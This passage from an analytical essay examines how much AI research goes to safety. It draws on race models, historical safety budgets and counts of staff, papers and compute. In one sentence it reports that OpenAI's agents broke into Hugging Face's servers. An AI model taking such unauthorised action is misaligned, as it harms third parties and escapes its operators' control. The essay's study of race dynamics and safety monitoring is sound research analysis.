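A_c and A_d are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and m is the share of machines in production, which the four economists set at one third. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change.

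Suppose σ is 3 and dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology. The exponent is 4/3, so clean research pays only about 40 percent as much as dirty research, and every scientist works on dirty technology. A subsidy that multiplies the profit from clean research by just over 2.5 would move them all to clean research. If they then improve clean technology by 2 percent a year while dirty technology does not improve, clean technology catches up in 35 years. The subsidy needed shrinks as the gap narrows, and after clean technology catches up, scientists prefer clean research without a subsidy.

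A temporary subsidy can therefore redirect a field permanently. Growth is slow during the transition, because scientists spend decades improving the worse technology. If the government in the example waits ten years while dirty technology keeps advancing by 2 percent a year, the transition takes 45 years, and the subsidy has to start by multiplying profits by almost 3.3. The four economists also recommend a carbon tax, since a research subsidy does little about the pollution that existing technology causes in the meantime. If buyers can't switch easily enough (σ below 1.5 in this example), a temporary subsidy will not prevent disaster, because the economy keeps using more of the dirty input as it grows.

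The model suits safe technologies that can replace dangerous ones, such as a reactor design that cannot melt down. Much safety work produces no such replacement. Better containment in a virology laboratory, for example, does not compete with the laboratory's products, and few customers would pay extra for it. A subsidy for such research would have to last as long as the danger does, because the market would never sustain the research on its own.

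The result also reverses when buyers want two things together. With σ at 0.5, a field half as advanced as the other pays about 26 percent more, so scientists move to whatever is holding the product back. Self-driving cars may work this way, since people won't buy a fast car that crashes. But buyers are paying for passenger safety, which is not the same as protection against a catastrophe.

### Credit for being first

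Many researchers care more about recognition than profit. In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton described how much scientists value priority, the credit for making a discovery first. How much credit they get depends on how important their colleagues think the result is, regardless of how many other people would have found the same thing a month later.

Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two problems, and each has a 10 percent chance of solving the one she picks. Colleagues give nine times as much credit for solving the first, though society values both solutions equally. If each researcher picks the problem that offers her more expected credit, 98 people work on the first and two on the second. The first is then almost certain to be solved, while the second has a 19 percent chance. Moving 20 people from the first to the second would raise the second's chance to 90 percent and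 lower the first's by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The desire for credit also draws some researchers away from a crowded topic, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In the example, the first researcher to move to the neglected problem can expect more credit because she has no rivals there. If each researcher worked on the problem she considered most important, nobody would leave. How many leave depends on what their colleagues admire. Colleagues can easily check and compare benchmark scores, but it is hard to credit anyone for a catastrophe that did not happen, so AI researchers probably get more credit for capability work. Prizes and respected journals for safety research could change this cheaply, although they would also reward papers that only look like safety progress.

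Competing to be first affects how carefully people work as well as what they work on. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found in *Race to the Bottom* (2021) that structural biologists competed hardest over the most promising proteins, finished those projects fastest and produced lower-quality structures for them. Firms racing for a market face the same temptation to rush, and may skip safety work.

### Dividing resources in a race

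Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom". Doom is a catastrophe that hits every firm, including those that lost the race or never entered.

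One paper finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. It also finds that firms expect to gain from AGI if the market is smaller than a critical size, but if it is larger, they expect to lose and race anyway. The effect of extra resources on the risk of doom also changes sign at this size.

A simplified version of the working paper's model, with invented numbers, shows how all of this can happen. Suppose being first and safe is worth 1 to a firm, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and doom is worth −1 to every firm. The chance of doom, d, is half the share of resources that the winner spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. If they all spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 20 percent a year.

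A firm that wins now gets 1 − 2d on average. If the race goes on, someone will reach AGI later, and the firm's average payoff at that moment is

v = (1 − d)/n − d

where n is the number of firms. It wins only one time in n, but it suffers from every catastrophe. Let q, a number below 1, be the discount for having to wait. If a firm increases its spending on speed by 1 percent, it becomes 1 percent more likely to win at any moment, and it also makes its own AGI 1 percent more dangerous. The division is right for the firm when the two effects balance:

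(1 − 2d) − qv = 2d

The left side is the gain from winning now instead of letting the race continue, and the right side is the loss from the added danger. The table gives the solution when firms share the same pool equally. In the last column, every firm has twice the resources.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of doom | Firm's average payoff when AGI arrives | Risk with doubled resources |
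|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 15.5% | +0.69 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 22.4% | +0.16 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 54% | 27.2% | −0.13 | 27.7% |
| 10 | 58% | 28.8% | −0.22 | 29.7% |

Adding firms lowers v, which makes letting the race continue less attractive, so each firm assigns more researchers to reaching AGI sooner. The average wait for AGI falls from about 16 years with one firm to 10 with three.

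The critical size here is three firms. Doubling everyone's resources brings AGI closer. With two firms, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, so continuing the race becomes more attractive and both can be more careful. With five, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, so bringing it closer makes every firm try harder to be the one that at least gets the prize.

The change is small next to the effect of the number of firms. It also relies on the assumption, shared by Gan's models, that danger depends on the share of resources spent on safety. If danger depended on the amount instead, as in Aschenbrenner's, extra resources would add protection directly and would also reduce the risk for somewhat larger numbers of firms. Nobody has estimated the critical size for real AI companies, so the model can't show whether their growing budgets are making the race safer. It does show that bigger budgets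 need not be dangerous in every market.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), why a firm would race to develop a technology that it expects to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would affect the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. Their calls for regulation may be both sincere and self-interested, because a rule that slows every firm eases the pressure on each to cut safety.

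### The size of the lead

An older model puts more weight on how close the competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assigns each team a random level of capability. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

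When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety follows in two steps:

1. The second team will cut its safety only until winning is no better than losing. That happens at s₂ = s₁(1 − e), where s₁ is the leader's safety.
2. The leader can afford to be safer than the second team by exactly its lead in capability, Δ, so s₁ − s₂ = Δ.

Together these give s₁ = Δ/e, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's AI is safe 20 percent of the time. If a loser keeps half the value of winning, the AI is safe 40 percent of the time.

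With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead over second place is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so with full enmity the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the number of competitors, but for a different reason. In their model, a crowded market changes how firms divide their resources even if no firm is ahead.

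Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risk when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts safety as much as it must to compete, but it may cut less if it is unsure.

### What makes labs hurry

Racing firms speed up partly to win and partly because they ignore most of the harm they might do to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives. Gan models three equal laboratories in the dangerous last stretch of AI development. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to customers. Racing laboratories use 50 percent for research, and Gan keeps his earlier assumption of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

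Each laboratory asks whether another month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard enough to be worth accepting. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points, because that is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A racing laboratory demands about 8.3 points:

- 0.25 points make up for its later profits.
- 0.50 points arise because it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The other two thirds fall on its rivals.
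- 7.5 points make up for the lower chance of winning the market.

The next table removes the motives one at a time.

| | Computing power for research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

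Removing the reward for arriving first closes about 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if laboratories already count all the hazard they add, removing the reward closes only the remaining 39 percent. Because the two motives multiply each other, neither has a single correct share of the gap. Gan averages these two figures and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest for the market.

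That percentage depends on his starting assumptions. He chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend 50 percent on research. At a 75 percent risk, only a very strong contest could make them spend that much. When he starts from a 25 percent risk, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and ignoring the harm to others becomes the larger cause.

In Gan's model, the number of laboratories strongly affects both research spending and risk. With two laboratories, each spends 11 percent on research and the risk is 53 percent. With four, each spends the maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. Each laboratory keeps its own computing power when another enters, whereas firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool, so each firm's share shrinks.

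### When rivals hold back

A shared danger might also persuade rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

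A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make perpetual racing as costly as it really is:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race. Each would rather race than move together at the speed of safety.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
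- Above (1 − g)a, they can sustain restraint, and racing whatever the rival does is no longer an equilibrium.

In one example, a is 2, b is 1, g is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1. Measured in units of its current profit rate, a firm's future is worth 0.40 if both firms hold back and 0.345 if both race, so both would be better off holding back. But a firm that slows down for a while when its rival keeps racing gets slightly less than 0.340, so neither gains by slowing down alone.

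In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a bigger disaster need not stop the race, because the shared catastrophe cancels out of a competitor's decision. The models disagree about whether a firm can reduce the risk it faces by slowing down. Slowing down doesn't help if its rival would build the same dangerous system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it sometimes does, because the danger depends on the leading firm, and a leader who pauses can count on the follower to stop after catching up.

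This restraint requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If new models stay secret before release, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, cooperation fails if the secrecy lasts longer than joint racing would take to raise profits by about 84 percent. Openness therefore helps here, whereas it raised the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams make one choice and can't react to what they learn. AI companies make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better as long as they have time to react.

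Fudenberg and Koh take the growth of safety as given, so the firms in their model do not divide researchers between the two kinds of work. Their results still give another reason for safety research, because restraint is easier to sustain when the threshold rises faster. Each firm then gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

### Customers, courts and reputation

Firms also compete on safety when customers can notice it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. One of these might be a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes lose the agency money and damage its reputation, so it can compete better if it trains the chatbot to make fewer of them.

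The businesses in this model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because part of what each gains comes from taking sales from the others. The supplier of the language model may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every business that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit in the fees it negotiates. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, though a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

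Tsoy has good reason to exclude catastrophes from his model. Businesses can learn which product is safer from frequent small accidents, but not from a catastrophe that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same distinction. It argues that fierce competition should bring considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but that frontier AI companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to understand the worst risks. As evidence, it cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

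Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, has a similar gap. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that kills everyone in the United States. Even if a court could collect every dollar, the company could pay only about 0.03 percent of the $3,300 trillion that those lives are worth at $10 million each, so liability would give it reason to prevent only that share of the harm. Compulsory insurance would at least make the company pay in advance, and an insurer could charge less to companies that do more safety work. But the insurer couldn't cover a loss of that size either, and it would have to base the premium on the same disputed guesses as everyone else.

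Concern for reputation influences a company most when the company would survive its mistakes and its customers could go elsewhere. It may therefore move researchers towards preventing embarrassing answers and away from preventing catastrophes. A company could report that a substantial share of its researchers work on safety, even if most of that work is on preventing embarrassing answers.

### Changing the incentives

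Governments could make the inputs to AI more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and p is its performance:

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

p = B · X_p^β

X_s and X_p are the amounts of computing power used for safety and performance, and A and B measure how productive each use is. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power, while θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both one half, the odds fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

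When developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ exceeds α/β, a condition that resembles a positive scale effect in the hazard function. Jensen and colleagues checked this result numerically over many combinations of values but did not prove it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of resources depends instead on the number of firms. Both findings are reasons not to restrict computing power without knowing more, but a regulator would have to measure different things to act on each one.

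Subsidies can backfire too. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a small subsidy to one developer can make its competitor cut safety to keep up. A very large subsidy pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards 100 percent, because the competitor no longer matters and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. That result fails if the developer wants better performance for its own sake, and achieving it requires a government to create a near-monopoly in a very powerful technology.

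Subsidising the most cautious developer isn't always the best choice. If one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, helping it may lead the reckless rival to cut corners, and in many cases it is safer to subsidise the reckless one. Helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if the winner's system alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve. This is partly because developers can spend subsidised computing power on performance. Paying for safety researchers directly would avoid this problem, unless the developer then moved its own safety budget to capability work.

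Reducing the number of competitors lowers the risk in most of these models. Dziuda suggests also supporting the remaining firms so that they can afford both safety and progress. Customers would probably pay higher prices, and a company with few rivals would have less commercial reason to prevent everyday accidents. In the model UChicago Harris describes, a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed leads private firms to be more careful.

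A single company could instead promise to slow down. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to a believable promise by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three laboratories in his model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The same cut by all three would lower the chance to 6 percent. When the prize for winning is small relative to what every surviving laboratory keeps, rivals may speed up slightly in response to a small cut.

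The common rule is the most effective remedy in Gan's model, but it delays the most advanced AI by more than four years, and he does not count what the public would lose by waiting. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent. Competitors who agree on a research pace may also break competition law, and each would gain by cheating. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model, although the audits could lower the risk by improving safety work. Labs would race faster in response and lose some of that gain, as they do in his calculations when every lab has to spend more on safety.

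If his laboratories published every capability discovery immediately, they would slow down as much as under the common rule, and no one would have to enforce a limit. Research would no longer put any of them ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. But a company that kept one important result secret would restart the race. Publication also gives the discoveries to foreign competitors and to anyone who wants to misuse them, so for a dangerous technology it could create a hazard that the model leaves out.

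## How fields have divided their researchers in practice

Governments have sometimes protected work on a new technology's dangers by funding it separately, so that it does not compete with work that brings profits or prizes. The clearest case is the Human Genome Project, the 1990–2003 effort to map human DNA.

### Five percent of the genome budget

James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project, decided on his own that 3 to 5 percent of its budget would go to studies of the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. He announced this at a press conference, in answer to a reporter's question. In 1993 Congress required at least 5 percent, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, NHGRI (2014). The rule still covers the money the institute gives to outside researchers. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI)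 Research Program* (2024) reports a set-aside of $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, which implies about $470 million in total outside funding.

The money pays for research and training on questions such as who may see the results of a genetic test, and whether employers and insurers will use them fairly. Little of this is safety work in the sense of lowering the chance of a catastrophe. But the arrangement is a rare real example of a fixed-share rule, and it has lasted more than thirty years.

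ELSI research had some influence on policy and institutions, though this was slow to appear. The research didn't change how biologists mapped the genome. According to The Scientist's *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*, some scientists and members of Congress had criticised the programme as ineffective by the time it had spent about $20 million. In *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, Benowitz cites a Stanford critic, Paul Billings, who thought the programme had fallen short on regulation. Benowitz also reports that a growing number of biomedical institutions were setting up their own ethics committees on the ELSI model.

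Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether a programme funded from the genome institute's budget can serve the public interest. One reason for doubt is that researchers who hope for another grant from an institute that exists to advance genomics have little incentive to ask whether genomics should slow down.

### Nanotechnology's health and safety research

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. It has included environmental, health and safety research since it began in 2000, but has not reserved a fixed percentage of spending for it. Congress assigned responsibilities for this research in a 2003 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and the share then depended on what each agency chose to spend.

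The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* reports nearly $650 million for safety research since 2005 and almost $18 billion for the whole initiative since 2001, counting the request for 2012. The first sum is 3.6 percent of the second, but the share since 2005 is higher because the $18 billion covers four earlier years as well. If those years accounted for a sixth of the total, the share would be 4.3 percent. The initiative also spent more than $350 million on education and on ethical, legal and social research. Counting that as safety work would raise the share to well over 5 percent.

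By 2008 manufacturers were making and using a rapidly growing number of nanoscale materials before research had established which of them harm people or the environment. Members of Congress and outside experts were pressing the Bush administration to spend more of the $1.5 billion programme on studying the risks. Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008) adds that the programme still had no well-designed and adequately funded plan for this work. Safety research can change a technology only if a regulator or manufacturer acts on the findings, and campaigners were also petitioning the Environmental Protection Agency for stricter regulation.

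### Reactor safety without a guaranteed share

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It paid for safety research, but no law reserved a percentage for that work, so its officials decided how much to spend.

Much of the early work examined what would happen after a reactor lost its cooling water. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of reactor safety, lists test facilities at Oak Ridge and elsewhere where researchers studied whether a containment building would hold in the radioactive material. As reactors grew, regulators relied more on emergency cooling systems to prevent the fuel from melting, with very little experimental evidence that these systems worked. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose since the early 1960s. Weak management, a change of design and cuts in funding delayed it for years.

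Milton Shaw took over reactor development at the AEC in late 1964. He had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme, and according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024) he shared Rickover's belief in preventing accidents through excellent workmanship, quality control and backup systems. The Navy's reactors and the Shippingport power station had run for a decade without serious problems. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, officials came to see the national laboratories' safety research as unnecessary, or as something industry could do. They suddenly cut this research back and later ended it. Shaw seems to have consulted the laboratories' senior staff little, if at all.

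A good record is weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a group of reactors had run for a combined 500 years without a meltdown. If the true rate were one meltdown in 167 reactor-years, there would be a 5 percent chance of that record. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would average one meltdown about every 20 months. The naval record also came from small reactors with highly trained crews, while utilities were ordering much larger reactors.

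Safety questions eventually led the AEC to announce new requirements for emergency cooling in December 1973, after two years of public hearings. The requirements applied to the type of reactor that utilities were already building. The laboratories' research into alternative designs had ended along with their safety research, so the United States had fewer chances to switch to a safer kind of reactor.

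A guaranteed share of the budget like ELSI's would have kept the laboratories' safety researchers employed. It wouldn't have obliged Shaw to take their advice, and neither ELSI nor the nanotechnology programme had the power to stop anything. A reserved budget is most useful when a few quiet years lead the people in charge to believe, as the AEC wrongly did, that they have solved the problem.

### Counting the people in AI safety

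No law reserves a share of AI research for safety, and the leading companies don't publish a breakdown of their staff. When they declined to provide one for a Bloomberg column in March 2026, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 percent.

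This is a share of all employees, including those in sales and law, so the share of researchers who work on safety could be much higher. If a third of the 11,000 did research and all 373 safety staff were among them, about 10 percent of researchers would work on safety. But Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, including people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in programmes that pay for finding bugs. If only half of the 373 did research on catastrophic risks, the share would fall to about 5 percent.

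OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none offered another number. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, and that far more people there than the 119 Glass.ai found work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. Outsiders can't check whether this is true.

The Longterm Wiki estimates that the whole AI safety field had 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. The 2025 figure comes from listing organisations known for AI safety and estimating the relevant staff of each from its website. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

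Glass.ai found almost three times as many people at Anthropic about six months later. The company was growing, but most of the gap probably comes from Glass.ai's wider definition. The smaller entries are uncertain too. A member of a Berkeley research centre listed with 10 people counted about 18, while an employee of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from advanced AI. The list also omits academics who do safety research but don't belong to a safety organisation. Fellowship programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so the total for 2025 is probably out of date.

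Capability researchers are even harder to count. The four companies have more than 10,600 employees whom Glass.ai did not identify as working on safety, but many of them do no research. Many capability researchers also work at Meta, at Chinese companies and in universities. Dividing 1,100 by any of these counts would therefore give a precise-looking but unreliable safety share.

### Safety's share of publications

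Papers are easier to count than researchers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that tracks scientific publications, found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts this at about 2 percent of AI research, under a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns. The number of safety articles grew by 312 percent over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

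To sort the articles, ETO wrote simple rules based on features such as keywords and publication year. It kept the rules whose labels were right at least 74 percent of the time, and used those labels to train a program that classified the remaining articles. The resulting share is therefore an estimate and covers only articles with an English title and abstract.

Safety research is also spreading to new countries. In the later data from ETO's *AI safety*, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and authors at Chinese ones to 6,772. The yearly number grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most articles, although the tenth had only 76, so article counts evidently provide little information about the companies that build the most advanced models.

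*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most important machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes. It classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The share of AI safety papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

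This definition is narrower than ETO's in some ways, since it excludes papers on fairness and on ordinary reliability. It still gives a higher share, probably because the conferences publish more work on the newest models and because the share rose fastest after 2023, when ETO's data end.

Most of the 4.2 percent comes from three topics: interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457) and adversarial robustness (298). All three can also make a model more useful, which is the sorting problem described earlier. Without alignment training, which includes work on human feedback, the safety share is 3.4 percent. Without any of the three, it is 1.6 percent. Only nine papers in eight years were about control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy AI could do.

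In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had one, and these made up about 1.3 percent of all accepted papers that year. The true figure is somewhat higher because the search missed some affiliations. Most of the growth in safety papers has therefore come from researchers outside the safety organisations. Some may have changed topic, and others may be doing work they would have described differently in 2019.

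Publications are least reliable as a measure of research inside companies. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which surprised him because Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not included.

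Another reader raised the more serious problem that companies publish much of their safety research but keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable. Suppose a company finishes 100 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 10 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety ones. Safety would make up 44 percent of its publications but 9 percent of its research. If the company later published less of its capability work, safety's share of its publications would rise even if its researchers all kept doing the same work.

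### Spending and computing power

Donors gave AI safety about $110 million to $130 million in 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki. The money comes from few sources. Among the conference papers, 120 acknowledge the foundation Open Philanthropy, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is about as much each day as donors gave AI safety in all of 2024.

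Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI used about 12 percent. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they allocate their computing power.

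Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead reported that Anthropic devoted between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring. That range appears to combine two separate figures, and the article mentions only monitoring when the figures cover safety work in general. Readers of one article could think the safety share is twice as high as readers of the other do.

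The 6 percent excludes computing power used to serve customers. If research and development used half of the $10 billion, and if that week was typical, Anthropic spent about $300 million on computing power for safety in three months. That is more than twice what donors gave the whole field in 2024, though it is a small share of the company's research.

The next table shows how the safety share changes with the definition.

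| What counts as safety work | Total it belongs to | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety-related job, broadly defined | All staff at four AI companies, 2026 | at most 3.4% |
| Articles on safety, security and related concerns | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Papers a language model labels as AI safety | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| The same | The same conferences, 2026 only | 8.3% |
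| The same, without interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 1.6% |
| Safety papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder | The same conferences, 2026 only | about 1.3% |
| Anthropic's own label for safety work | Its research computing power, one week in July 2026 | about 6% |

Every figure is below 10 percent, but the 2026 conference share is more than six times as high under one definition as under another. A company's promise of a particular share therefore means little unless the company also says what it will count.

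### The 20 percent pledge and the one-third proposal

OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote resources to safety in July 2023. It formed a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would give this problem 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years.

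The team never received the promised computing power, according to people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Quartz, drawing on the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for specialised chips. Leike resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that his team had been short of computing power. OpenAI closed the team the same week. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, found that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

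Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety share would have shrunk, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing power the company had in 2023. If that computing power tripled every year, roughly as fast as the company's spending on it has grown (You), 1 unit in the first year would become 3, 9 and 27 units in the next three, for a total of 40. A fifth of a unit each year would come to 0.8 units, or 2 percent of the total, and in the fourth year the team would get only 0.7 percent of that year's computing power. To keep the safety share from shrinking, a pledge would have to be a percentage of each year's computing power.

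In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and many co-authors proposed such a target in *Science*. They called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is well above every share in the table, and it covers more than preventing catastrophes. We can't judge from Jones's calculations whether a third is the right amount, because they express safety spending as a share of GDP.

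Anthropic's 6 percent is far below the target of a third, if computing power stands in for the whole budget. The company could reach the target by moving 27 of every 100 units from other research to safety, which would make safety research more than five times as large. If it left its other research alone, it would have to expand safety research almost eightfold, from 6 units to 47. Adding computers would be easier than adding experienced safety researchers, who take years to train.

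OpenAI now also reports a 20 percent figure for safety, but for monitoring rather than research. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A job that used 100 units of computing now uses 120, so monitoring takes about 17 percent of the total. This spending has an advantage over a research budget because it grows automatically with the work it monitors. But it pays for applying existing methods, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to invent methods for systems that people can no longer supervise.

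### Where safety researchers have gone

Other staff concerned about safety left OpenAI around the same time as Sutskever and Leike. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left as of May 2024. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of the growth model, whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed over an alleged leak. Of ten people in research and policy roles who contributed to a post about safety grants in December 2023, only three were still at OpenAI five months later. By August, nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of highly advanced AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

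Many of the safety researchers who left OpenAI continued to do safety work elsewhere, so their departures changed the share of researchers working on safety at OpenAI much more than in the field as a whole. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports. About six months later he moved to Thinking Machines, a new company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, another OpenAI safety leader, also joined it.

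Moves within a company can matter more than departures. OpenAI's Preparedness team tracks catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In July 2024 the company removed Aleksander Mądry as the team's head and reportedly assigned him to AI reasoning, which is capability work. His successor left the role in 2025 to work on health care applications. Neither man changed employer, so a count of departures would miss both moves. OpenAI said that it had spread the team's work across several other groups, which also makes the researchers doing that work harder to count.

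Some people who leave over safety start their own companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company more focused on safety, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Anthropic employs 119 of the 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai found, almost a third. It has also become one of the largest developers of advanced AI. In the race models, adding a competitor makes everyone hurry, so Anthropic's safety research has to be weighed against the pressure it puts on its rivals, though nobody has measured the effect of either.

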